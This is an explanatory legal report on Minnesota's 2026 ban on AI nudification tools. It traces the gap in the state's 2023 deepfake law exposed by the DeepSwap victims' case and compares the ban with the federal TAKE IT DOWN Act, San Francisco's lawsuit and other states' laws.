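# Erin Maye Quade's nudification bill and American deepfake law

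## Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law and the case it did not reach

Erin Maye Quade is a Democratic state senator from Apple Valley, Minnesota, and was the Senate's chief author of the state's 2023 law on deepfakes. In February 2025 she introduced Senate File 1119, a bill to hold the owners of apps and websites liable when their services turn photos of real people into realistic fake nudes. *S.F. No. 1119* (Premo, 2025), a summary by the Senate's counsel, describes the bill as a ban on letting users access, use or download such a tool, with a right to sue for anyone it injures. The House version, House File 1606, became law in May 2026 and took effect on August 1. A federal appeals court put it on hold on October 2 in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI.

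Nudification means altering or generating an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of a real person that the original image did not show. A nudified image is one kind of deepfake (spelled "deep fake" in Minnesota's statutes), which is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, made by technical means. Dissemination means passing an image to someone other than the person depicted, or publishing it. A man who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his laptop has nudified a photo but has not disseminated it. Maye Quade wrote a second bill to address cases like this.

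Federal law also limits what states can do. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online services from liability for content that others supply. A user who posts something unlawful on a social network is liable for it, but the network usually is not. FindLaw, a legal reference site, notes an exception for content that violates federal law, and adds that a site may police its users as it likes but has no duty to. The shield applies only if someone else supplied the content, which is much less clear for an image that the service's own software generated than for a post on a social network.

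### What the 2023 law covers

Press reports sometimes call Maye Quade simply the author of the 2023 law, but the Minnesota House summary lists her as chief author in the Senate and Representative Zack Stephenson as chief author in the House. She carried Senate File 1394. When Stangl (2023) summarized it for senators that March in *S.F. No. 1394*, the bill already would have allowed lawsuits over sexual deepfakes and made it a crime to use deepfakes in elections. The governor signed its companion, House File 1370, on May 26, 2023. The final votes were 131–0 and 66–1, according to LegiScan's *MN HF1370* (2023).

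Section 604.32 of the Minnesota Statutes lets the person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue whoever disseminated it. The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, requires her to show that the defendant disseminated the deepfake knowing that she had not consented to its public dissemination. The deepfake must realistically depict her in a sexual act or present another person's or computer-generated intimate parts as hers. She must also be identifiable, either from the image itself or from personal details displayed with it. "Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, or a partly or fully exposed nipple.

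Her consent to the making of the deepfake is no defense for someone who spreads it without her agreement. If she wins, she can recover her losses, including damages for mental anguish, along with the defendant's profits, her legal fees and up to $100,000 more. The statute calls this last sum a "civil penalty", a term that usually means money paid to the state, but here it goes to the plaintiff.

Section 617.262 makes much the same conduct a crime. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant disseminated the deepfake intentionally, but need only show that the defendant reasonably should have known the person had not consented, a lower standard than in a civil suit. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor. The maximum penalty rises to three years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both if any of seven aggravating factors applies, including intent to harass, intent to profit, and financial loss to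 the person depicted. Posting the deepfake on a website is another aggravating factor, so the gross misdemeanor applies mainly to people who share images privately.

Section 609.771 concerns elections, not nudity. As enacted, it criminalized disseminating a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It applied only if the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the item was a deepfake. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. A repeat offense within five years carries up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. Prosecutors, the person depicted and an injured candidate can also ask a court for an injunction.

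All three sections base liability on dissemination. Only section 617.262 defines the word, as "distribution to one or more persons, other than the individual depicted", or publication in a publicly available medium. Sending a fake to one friend is therefore enough, but making one is not. The legislators clearly considered the earlier stages, because the venue clause in section 617.262 allows a prosecution in a county where someone produced, stored or possessed a deepfake "in violation of this section". But that clause only determines where prosecutors may bring a case, and nothing else in the section makes producing, storing or possessing a deepfake a violation. The election section comes closest to punishing conduct before the sharing, since it also covers a contract to disseminate.

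The law also largely leaves online services alone. The civil section expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged, and the sexual-deepfake crime exempts internet services, phone companies and broadband providers from liability based solely on content from another person. The election section has no such clause.

### The women's case

In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise, a technology consultant, was on a work trip in Oregon when an acquaintance texted her with urgent news. On her estranged husband's computer, the acquaintance had found sexual images and videos of more than 80 women that he had made from their social media photos. CNBC's 2025 investigation, which Newsio reposted, gives the fullest account. The man had used DeepSwap, a site that merged the women's faces with other women's nude bodies. It requires no technical skill and charges $19.99 a month for premium features. One source photo came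 from a Guistolise family vacation and another from her goddaughter's college graduation. The women learned what he had made from pictures his wife took of his screen with her phone. The husband admitted making the deepfakes and told CNBC that he felt guilty and ashamed.

Molly Kelley, a law student who was then six months pregnant, discovered that she was in the collection too. She bought facial-recognition software to identify the other women. About half a dozen were still unidentified when CNBC reported the story.

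Kelley, Guistolise and a third woman, Megan Hurley, testified to a Minnesota House committee about the consequences on February 19, 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General later presented their testimony to a federal judge in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Kelley said the man had been her husband's best friend for 20 years, and that she stopped going to work out of fear about where the material was. Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while trying to recover and to help find and notify the other women.

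The facts meet most of the 2023 law's requirements. Software produced the fakes, and they were realistic. Hurley told Hoggard, in an interview for the television station FOX 9 (*Nudificaton ban*), that one "looked indistinguishable" from a photo of her in a bathtub. The fakes showed the women in sexual acts and presented other people's bodies as theirs, either of which meets the law's content requirement. The women could identify themselves, which is enough to meet the identification requirement, and they had not consented.

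The claim fails on the remaining element, dissemination. The man sent DeepSwap ordinary photographs, got deepfakes back and, so far as anyone could prove, kept them to himself. Unless he distributed them to another person, the women cannot sue him under section 604.32 and a prosecutor cannot charge him under section 617.262. The election section is not relevant. A lawyer might argue that DeepSwap itself disseminated the images when it delivered them to him, since he was not the person depicted. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the plaintiff would have to prove that the company knew she had not consented, and its terms of service prohibit users from uploading other people's private information without consent.

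Kelley told The 19th, in *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, that the state's "revenge porn" statute did not fit either, because there was no sign of ill intent and nobody had made the images consensually in the first place. Possessing the images was not a crime because all the women were adults. Guistolise did get a restraining order. Hurley filled out an online FBI crime report but said she never heard back.

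Accounts differ on whether the images got online. CNBC reported that, as far as the women knew, the deepfakes existed only on the man's computer. The 19th reported the same and added that Kelley had searched pornography sites for them. But FOX 9's *‘Nudified’ photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change* described the women's naked bodies as "shared over the Internet", and Hurley testified that there are "convincing graphic images and videos of me online for forever."

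The CNBC version has better support. Hurley told the network that she had asked an ex-boyfriend and other male friends to take a screenshot if they ever came across her in AI-generated pornography, "because we'd be able to prove dissemination at that point." In April 2026, Kelley still described the same problem in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*, saying that the burden of showing dissemination falls on victims and that "sometimes we just don't have it." Hurley may have been thinking of DeepSwap's servers. The site's policy is to keep material on servers in Ireland for seven days and then delete it, but the women feared that copies had survived somewhere.

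Nobody has shown that the deepfakes were disseminated, but that does not prove they weren't. Under the 2023 law, the time limit on a civil suit starts only when the plaintiff discovers that someone has disseminated the deepfake, so a woman whose images surfaced years from now could still sue if she could show who spread them. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, compared the position of victims who must wait like this to having the sword of Damocles over their heads.

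Kelley reached Maye Quade by video call in early August 2024, and several of the women told her their stories. Maye Quade responded by proposing that the law apply when the images are created rather than when they are shared. In an Associated Press report that First Amendment Watch carried in March 2025, she argued that the images cause harm by existing, not only by spreading. Speaking to CNBC, she compared her bill to the old laws against peeping through a window and taking explicit photos, which apply even if the peeper never shows the photos to anyone.

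### The election provision in court

Two federal lawsuits have challenged the election section. By September 2026, two years after the first was filed, neither had produced a ruling on whether the section violates the First Amendment.

In 2024, the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the period after absentee voting starts. It also required state and local candidates who violate the law to forfeit the nomination or office. The amendments may also have made violations harder to prove. *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle* (Karnowski, 2025) described the amended law as requiring knowledge or "reckless disregard", a stricter standard than the 2023 text's "reasonably should know". The federal appeals court, however, described the amendments as changing only timing and penalties.

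That description mattered in *Kohls v. Ellison*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies on YouTube, posted a mock campaign ad in July 2024 with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and the word "PARODY" in its title. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, shared Musk's post. In September 2024, Kohls and Franson sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement during the case. District Judge Laura Provinzino denied the request in January 2025. On the same day she struck out one of the state's two expert declarations. The declaration cited an article that does not exist, and its author had used ChatGPT, as the plaintiffs' lawyers recount on their case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

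The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, upheld the refusal on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. The court held that Kohls lacked standing, an injury that entitles a person to sue, because a video with a parody label is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing, since her post carried no label, but her request failed because she had waited sixteen months after the law's enactment to sue and had not sufficiently explained the delay. She argued that the delay should be measured from the 2024 amendment. The judges disagreed because the basic prohibition had been in place since May 2023 and Franson, as a legislator, had voted for it. They left the constitutional question to the district court.

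In *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026) asked the full court to take the case. They have a point on standing, because the statute has no exception for parody or disclaimers, and the Supreme Court's test requires only that a law "arguably" cover the plaintiff's speech. On delay, they cited Eighth Circuit precedents under which waiting counts against a plaintiff only if the harm has already happened and no order can undo it. The court denied rehearing, so the ruling on delay stands. Ellison has since cited the decision against xAI in the fight over the nudification ban.

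X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued separately in April 2025, claiming that the election section violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and that Section 230 overrides it. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that the court paused the constitutional claims to wait for the *Kohls* appeal but let the Section 230 claim proceed. On December 2, 2025, Provinzino dismissed that claim, again for lack of standing, so she did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as writing that X had not shown that it "ever disseminates deepfakes with the specific intent to injure a candidate" or sway an election. X's lawyer had admitted as much at the hearing. X lost because the statute requires that intent of whoever shares a deepfake,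 and a platform indifferent to its users' motives does not have it.

The free speech claim survived, and it may be the stronger one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Karnowski in 2025 that he was "almost positive" courts would strike down the election section, since the First Amendment has no exception for false political speech. Federal courts have blocked similar laws in California and Hawaii. Ellison's office replies that limits in the Minnesota law protect satire and parody.

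X has since amended its complaint. Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The district court has been holding the *Kohls* case for possible coordination with X's.

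## How the bill makes the tool's owner liable

The nudification ban puts liability on whoever runs the software, not on whoever makes or shares the picture. The ban, section 325E.91 of the Minnesota Statutes, applies to any person who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, sets no minimum size for the business and does not require fake nudes to be its main product. The ban therefore covers a general-purpose chatbot that will undress a person in a photo as well as a site like DeepSwap.

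The bill prohibits an owner from letting users access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. The owner of an app with an "undress" button breaks the rule on access. An owner who takes orders by message and sends back fake nudes breaks the rule on nudifying for others, even if no customer uses the software. The owner of a chatbot that returns a fake nude on request arguably breaks both.

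The advertising ban is broader because it forbids anyone to "advertise or promote" a service that does either of these things. An influencer paid to recommend a nudification app would break the law without owning any part of it. Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's House sponsor, complained that the apps are in nearly every app store. Her remark appears in *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026), a press release from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence group that backed the bill. The statute does not define "promote", and it is unclear whether a store promotes an app simply by listing it.

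### The definition of "nudify"

An image counts as nudified only if someone altered or generated it to show an intimate part that "an original unaltered image or video of an identifiable individual" did not show. It must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual, which excludes crude cartoons. A face swap qualifies even though the body is somebody else's, because a viewer would take it to be the body of the person whose face is shown.

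The definition is harder to apply to images made from a typed description, because it compares the fake with an original, and a user might ask for a nude of a famous actress without uploading any photo. The state could argue that any ordinary photo of her in clothes counts as the original, while a defendant could argue that the original must be a picture the user supplied. The state's reading seems better, because otherwise the word "generated" would add little.

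The test for whether a person is identifiable closely follows the 2023 law. The test first appeared in April 2026 in the Minnesota House's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026).

The meaning of "intimate part" has caused more trouble. The bill as introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), borrowed the 2023 law's narrow list of genitals, pubic area, anus and exposed nipple. The enacted law instead uses the criminal code's definition for sexual assault cases, section 609.341, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The inner thigh belongs on that list because the list helps courts decide which kinds of touching are sexual.

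The same list has odd results in a law about pictures, because many photos of people in shorts show an inner thigh and many photos of people in swimwear show part of a breast. Read literally, the ban covers an app that realistically swaps a woman's jeans for a bikini. xAI has since used this point to argue that the law is unconstitutional.

The change dates from March 28, 2025, when the Senate's Judiciary and Public Safety Committee replaced the whole text of the bill. The committee's report (Minnesota Senate, 2025) contains the new wording, but neither it nor the *Judiciary and Public Safety Committee Minutes* (Minnesota Senate, 2025) gives a reason for the change. According to the minutes, Senator Clare Oumou Verbeten moved the amendment, the committee adopted it by voice vote, and one person, Shannon Shevlin, testified on the bill. The committee dealt with more than 30 bills that day.

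The 2023 wording did not cover a realistic fake of a woman's bare buttocks, so there was a sensible case for widening it somewhat, whether or not the committee had that in mind. But the committee could have added bare buttocks and breasts without adding groins and inner thighs. The new list also fits poorly with how Maye Quade had described the bill to the same committee five weeks earlier. According to FOX 9's *‘Nudification’ fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion*, she said users could still give people purple hair, but "you just can't make them naked." The drafters may have used the criminal code's existing definition without thinking about swimsuits, though neither the minutes nor the committee's report confirms this.

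### The exemption for skilled work

The ban does not apply when a service "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify an image. Technical skill means substantial use of individual "technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs, shapes or controls the output. A traditional photo editor seems exempt, because making a convincing fake nude by hand takes skill. The same editor could lose the exemption if it added an AI feature that produced the image from a one-line instruction.

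The exemption requires the user to apply skill in making the picture itself. An image model that only an expert can install, but that then makes fakes at a keystroke, would probably not qualify. Nor would a professional retoucher who makes fake nudes to order, since the exemption depends on the customer's skill and the customer uses none. The test is what the service requires, not how much effort one user made. An owner might argue that a user who spent hours refining prompts was skillfully "directing" the output, but that argument fails if a beginner could have got a similar result from the same service in a minute.

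### What a plaintiff does not have to prove

The ban applies even if the person depicted consents. If a model uses an app to nudify a photo of herself, or lets her partner do it, the app's owner has violated the ban. In theory she could sue the owner, although she would struggle to show any harm.

Unlike the 2023 law, section 325E.91 does not require a plaintiff to prove what the defendant knew, and it provides no defense for an owner who tried to block nudification requests and failed. A court might interpret "allow" to require some awareness, since people do not usually allow what they have taken real steps to prevent, but the rule against nudifying on a user's behalf does not contain that word.

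The new law does not require dissemination, the element that Molly Kelley and the other women could not meet. An owner is liable once the service has made the image, even if nobody but the user ever sees it. The women probably cannot use the law for the images they found in 2024, because it covers only claims that arise on or after August 1, 2026.

The user who makes the image is not liable under the section. The statute allows a suit only against "the person who violated this section", and someone who uploads a photo to another person's app has not violated it. *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, the Minnesota House's account of the February 2026 hearing, instead described a right to sue whoever created the image.

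### Damages and penalties

A person depicted in a nudified image can sue the violator for up to three times her actual losses, including mental suffering. She can also seek punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. Minnesota courts have jurisdiction if either side lives in the state, and she can file in her home county.

Separately, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". The money goes to the state, which must spend it on services for crime victims, although FOX 9's 2025 report described it as damages for victims. According to *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a later 2026 law changed the grant provisions, and the penalties now go into the state's victims of crime account.

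The bill as introduced set a penalty of "not less than $500,000" for each unlawful use, with no upper limit. The March 2025 amendment also changed that minimum to a maximum. Under the final text, ten unlawful uses cost an owner at most $5 million, and a judge can order far less. The change matters most to small developers. Under the early text, the maker of a free photo app would have owed at least $500,000 if one teenager misused it once.

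The maximum still depends on what counts as one use, which the statute does not explain. Suppose a man opens a site, downloads its app and uploads 80 photos, each of a different woman. The maximum for the uploads is $40 million if each photo is a separate use, but $500,000 if the whole session is one use. Opening the site and downloading the app might add two more violations or none. It is also unclear whether uses outside Minnesota count.

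The penalty formula is hardest to apply to advertising. Promoting a nudification app violates the section, but an advertisement is not an access, a download or a use, so it is unclear how to calculate the $500,000 penalty. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the advertising, because the section also gives him his usual powers over unlawful business practices.

The final subdivision leaves Section 230 unchanged and requires courts to interpret the ban consistently with federal law. It adds little protection for owners, because a state cannot override a federal statute. It also does not settle whether Section 230 protects a service whose own software made the image.

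### From introduction to signature

The bill changed a good deal between February 2025 and May 2026.

| | As introduced, February 2025 | Senate committee text, March 2025 | Enacted law, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate part | The 2023 law's definition | Section 609.341 | Section 609.341 |
| Test for "nudify" | New intimate part *or* realistic depiction | New intimate part *and* realistic depiction | New intimate part *and* realistic depiction |
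| Services covered | Any website, app, software or program | Only services that create, generate or edit images or videos | Any website, app, software, program or other service |
| Nudifying on a user's behalf | No rule | Banned for images | Banned for images and videos |
| Penalty per access, download or use | At least $500,000 | At most $500,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Advertising ban | No | No | Yes |
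| Skill exemption | No | No | Yes |
| Section 230 clause | No | No | Yes |

Changing "or" to "and" in the test for "nudify" narrowed the bill considerably. Under the original wording, an obvious cartoon could have qualified because it revealed a new intimate part, and a genuine nude photograph arguably could have qualified because it was realistic. The committee that broadened the definition of "intimate part" also fixed both problems.

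On April 3, 2025, the Senate's commerce committee laid over, or set aside, Senate File 1119, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee Minutes* (2025). The bill never got a floor vote that year, but the Senate passed a version of the ban on April 30 (Plural Policy, *HF 2432*, 2025). It was one section of a large judiciary and public safety bill that also covered mortgage foreclosure and marriage licenses (Backhus, Premo and Turner, *H.F. No. 2432, 1st unofficial engrossment*, 2025). A conference committee of the two chambers then replaced that bill's entire text, and the version Governor Tim Walz signed on May 23 did not include the ban.

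The Minnesota House added the advertising ban, the skill exemption and the Section 230 clause in 2026. The advertising ban was already in the bill when the women testified on February 19, according to the House's account of the hearing. The other two seem to have first appeared in a draft amendment that House staff prepared a week later. The House commerce committee adopted all three provisions on March 10. It also left out the Senate's limit to services that create, generate or edit images or videos, so the skill exemption became the main protection for ordinary software.

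The House passed the bill 132–1 on April 23. Before the vote, members voted along party lines to reject an amendment that would have required age checks on websites with a large share of material harmful to minors. The Minnesota Legislature's status page for *SF 1119* (2025) shows that the Senate substituted the House bill for Maye Quade's on April 28. The Senate passed the House bill 65–0 the next day, and Walz signed it on May 7, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minnesota Senate adopted Bill prohibiting access to nudification technology (HF 1606)*.

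### The case for targeting the tool, and the objections

Maye Quade's main argument was that the apps are easy to use. At the first hearing, in February 2025, she told senators that anyone could turn a photo of their children or grandchildren into a realistic pornographic video, and that children could do the same to classmates and teachers. Under the bill, companies would have to switch these functions off. When it passed, she said in RAINN's press release that "the only way to protect Minnesotans" was to stop companies from allowing this use of their products.

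Sandi Johnson, a lawyer at RAINN, made the same case by analogy at the 2025 hearing. She said that when methamphetamine spread through Minnesota, lawmakers went after the chemicals used to make it. The analogy supports acting early, before anyone has been hurt. It is a weaker defense of this bill's wording, because cold medicine containing a methamphetamine ingredient stayed on sale with restrictions, while the bill bans nudification outright, even for people who consent.

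The minutes of the two Senate committee meetings in spring 2025 list no technology company or free speech group as a witness. The clearest objection came from Representative Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, during the House debate. He called the images vile but argued that the state was attacking "a software, a manufacturer" when it should pursue the perpetrators "with the full force of the law." He also pointed out that the bill would not stop anyone who knew how to make a fake on their own. Hanson replied that creating the content was the root of the problem and that existing law was too weak to catch many offenders, according to the Minnesota House's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*.

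Roach was right that the bill does not make the user liable and that its skill exemption excludes handmade fakes. But his alternative needed a law that Minnesota did not have, as the Kelley case had shown. After the bill was signed, MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, warned in *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* (2026) that the law could face First Amendment challenges because it regulates access to software instead of targeting unlawful conduct directly.

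A separate bill would have given Roach much of what he wanted. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), posted online the day after Walz signed the ban, would make it a felony to nudify an image of another person. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the person had not consented. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, a $4,000 fine or both. The bill has no exemption for skilled work, so it would cover a fake made by hand, and it would apply even if the image was never shared. It copies the ban's two-part definition of "nudify" but does not define "intimate part", so a court would have to choose between the narrow list in the 2023 law and the broader one in section 609.341.

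## The TAKE IT DOWN Act, San Francisco's lawsuit and other states' laws

Congress passed its own law on sexual deepfakes, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a year before Minnesota banned nudification, but the act would not have helped Molly Kelley and the other women. The law, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires online platforms to remove such images on request.

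### The federal crime

The crime covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which the Act defines as intimate images of identifiable people, made or altered with software or other technical means, that a reasonable person viewing the whole image could not distinguish from real ones. The Act does not settle whether a fake with a visible "made with AI" label meets that last requirement. A defendant could argue that it does not, because anyone who reads the label knows the image is fake. A prosecutor would answer that the label does not make the body look any less real.

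For a fake of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Psychological harm is enough, so a man who posts a fake nude of a coworker as a joke commits the crime if she suffers as a result. The crime does not cover images that are a matter of public concern. For a fake of a child, the prosecutor must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Images that qualify as child pornography fall under other federal laws.

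The maximum sentence is two years in prison for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a child. The court must also order restitution to the victim and make the offender forfeit any proceeds.

The Act does not define "publish". Posting a fake on a public website clearly counts, but it is less clear whether texting one to a single friend does, although Minnesota's 2023 law covers that. Making a fake and keeping it on one's own computer is not a crime under the Act, but threatening to publish it in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress someone is. The maximum sentence for such a threat is 18 months in prison if the person depicted is an adult and 30 months if the person is a minor. No one has reported that the man who nudified the Minnesota women's photos made such a threat.

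In June 2026 the Justice Department seized website domains that carried digitally forged sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### The 48-hour removal rule

Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to report intimate images of themselves. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith the image is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped or edited copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

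The rule applies to sites and apps that mainly host material from users, and to those that regularly publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. The Act does not give victims a right to sue the person who posted the image or a platform that ignores a removal request. Congress has considered a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would give victims of sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue.

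When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that had not set up a removal process. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the agency also sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites. The FTC threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but its template for the letters states that they are not a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

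The letters show that the agency thinks the rule can apply to nudification sites as well as social networks. But a removal process does little for someone who does not know an image exists. DeepSwap made images for one customer at a time, and Kelley could not have told the company where to find hers before she knew they existed. Even if she had known, the site could have complied by deleting its own copy, leaving the man's copy on his computer.

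Free speech advocates object that the rule invites false reports. Someone who dislikes a lawful image, such as a news photograph of a topless protester, could report it as nonconsensual. Unlike federal copyright law, which has a similar removal system, the Act sets no penalty for a false report and gives whoever posted the image no right to contest its removal. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal rule. Platforms also have a strong incentive to remove too much, because leaving up a nonconsensual image could cost them $53,088 and the Act protects them from claims over anything they remove in good faith.

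The short deadline is justified because a wrongly removed image can go back up, while a fake nude that stays online for a week may spread too far to remove completely. But this does not justify the lack of a penalty for false reports, which Congress could have added without slowing down honest requests.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco used laws not written for nudification to go after the sites that make the images. On August 15, 2024, City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the most popular ones. People had visited them more than 200 million times in the first six months of that year, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). One site told customers to "imagine wasting time taking her out on dates" when they could use the site to get her nudes.

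Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" means that violating another statute can also violate this one. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) relies on California laws against sharing sexual deepfakes and intimate images, and on a federal statute about disclosing intimate images. It also invokes state and federal obscenity and child pornography laws against the owners whose sites accepted photos of children. The city seeks to close the sites and collect a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

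The laws the city cites for images of adults concern disclosure or distribution, so it faces a version of Kelley's problem. The city argues that a site distributes an image by delivering it to the customer, and that the site also aids customers who spread the image further. A court might reject the first argument, just as a Minnesota court might if someone made it about DeepSwap. The city could then fall back on its claim that making nudified images is "unfair" whether or not anybody shares them.

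The first settlement came in May 2025. Briver LLC, a New Mexico company that the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business permanently. By June 2, 10 sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

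In February 2026, Chiu gave Mantzarlis (2026) a fuller account of the lawsuit, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The city had served eight defendants, and Richard Tang of Illinois had become the second to settle. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least three companies. The city was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu, who lives in China. Eleven of the original sites were down, "at least in California".

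Those results are real, but they are weak evidence that Chiu's reading of the law is right, because a court can approve a settlement or enter a default judgment without hearing opposing arguments. Legal experts warned in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) that a defendant who fought the case could also raise free speech objections.

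### Reaching operators abroad

Seven of the 10 defendants named in the amended complaint are outside the United States: three in Estonia, two in Spain, one in Britain and one in China. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) when the suit was filed that Chiu had "an uphill battle". But she predicted that if the owners ignored the case, the city might win by default and get orders affecting the registrars that manage the sites' domain names.

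Some registrars agreed to help take sites down during the investigation, so the city did not have to wait for such orders. Chiu said his office had traced the owners of the first 10 sites partly by contacting the search and payment companies the sites relied on, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI*. The complaint describes how the sites depended on such companies. Clothoff's customers, for instance, could sign in with Google, Apple, Discord or X accounts and, the city believes, pay through PayPal, Venmo or Apple Pay. The city has asked the court to order registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login providers to stop serving the defendants' sites.

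So a prosecutor can shut down a foreign site without getting its owner into court, but the owner can still open another. San Francisco predicts in its complaint that several defendants will do this.

In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized the domains of 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The investigation began after one woman complained. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reported that the seizures were based on a state law against dissemination, that prosecutors had charged no one, and that District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged many more sites were still running.

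Minnesota would have the same trouble enforcing its nudification ban. A penalty of $500,000 per use has little effect on a company in Tallinn that ignores the lawsuit, and the ban puts no express duty on registrars or payment companies. The attorney general could get an injunction against the owner and then hope that registrars cooperate, as some did with Chiu.

A victim who sues on her own must first work out which site made the image. Chiu's deputy Yvonne Meré said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that nudified images carry no marks linking them to a particular site. The Minnesota women knew the site, but a woman who finds a fake of herself on a pornography site usually has no way to learn which site made it. The ban is much easier to enforce against a company with offices and money in the United States,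 such as xAI.

### Other states' laws

By June 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState, though some cover only AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states in January 2026, 18 of which had laws on both child abuse material and intimate images of adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state laws on these images in force, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

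Many states extended older laws on sharing real intimate images. Arizona did this in 2025 by expanding its crime of disclosing intimate images to include realistic fakes, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. Florida and Utah have also enacted removal rules for platforms. Laws like these have the same gap as Minnesota's 2023 law.

The Texas penal code applies to anyone who "knowingly produces or distributes" a sexual deepfake by electronic means without the consent of the person depicted. A 2025 state bill widened the crime from videos to "deep fake media". Because producing the fake is itself a crime, a Texas prosecutor could probably have charged a man who did what Kelley's family friend did.

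#### Texas's age-check law

Texas also regulates the tools through *H.B. No. 581*, which took effect on September 1, 2025. It extends the state's age-check rules for pornography sites to businesses that offer the public a tool for making sexual images of recognizable people. The business must verify that each user is at least 18 and ensure that the person whose face and body the tool uses is an adult who has consented.

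Texas exempts a business if its terms of use prohibit such images and it takes technical steps to prevent them, such as filtering out sexual images before users see them. The exemption matters most for general-purpose image generators. A company with reasonable filters remains exempt even if a determined user occasionally gets past them.

The bill allows a penalty for breaking the consent rule, but the amount depends on the number of days without proper age checks, the identity records kept illegally, and the minors who got access because age checks were missing. If a site checked every user's age but never asked about consent, it is unclear whether a court could fine it.

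#### California's law on nudification services and their suppliers

California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, targets any service whose "primary purpose" is to create sexual deepfakes. The law treats the owner of such a service as having created and disclosed the images, and presumes the owner knew that the person depicted had not consented unless the owner has that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to upload photos without permission is not a defense.

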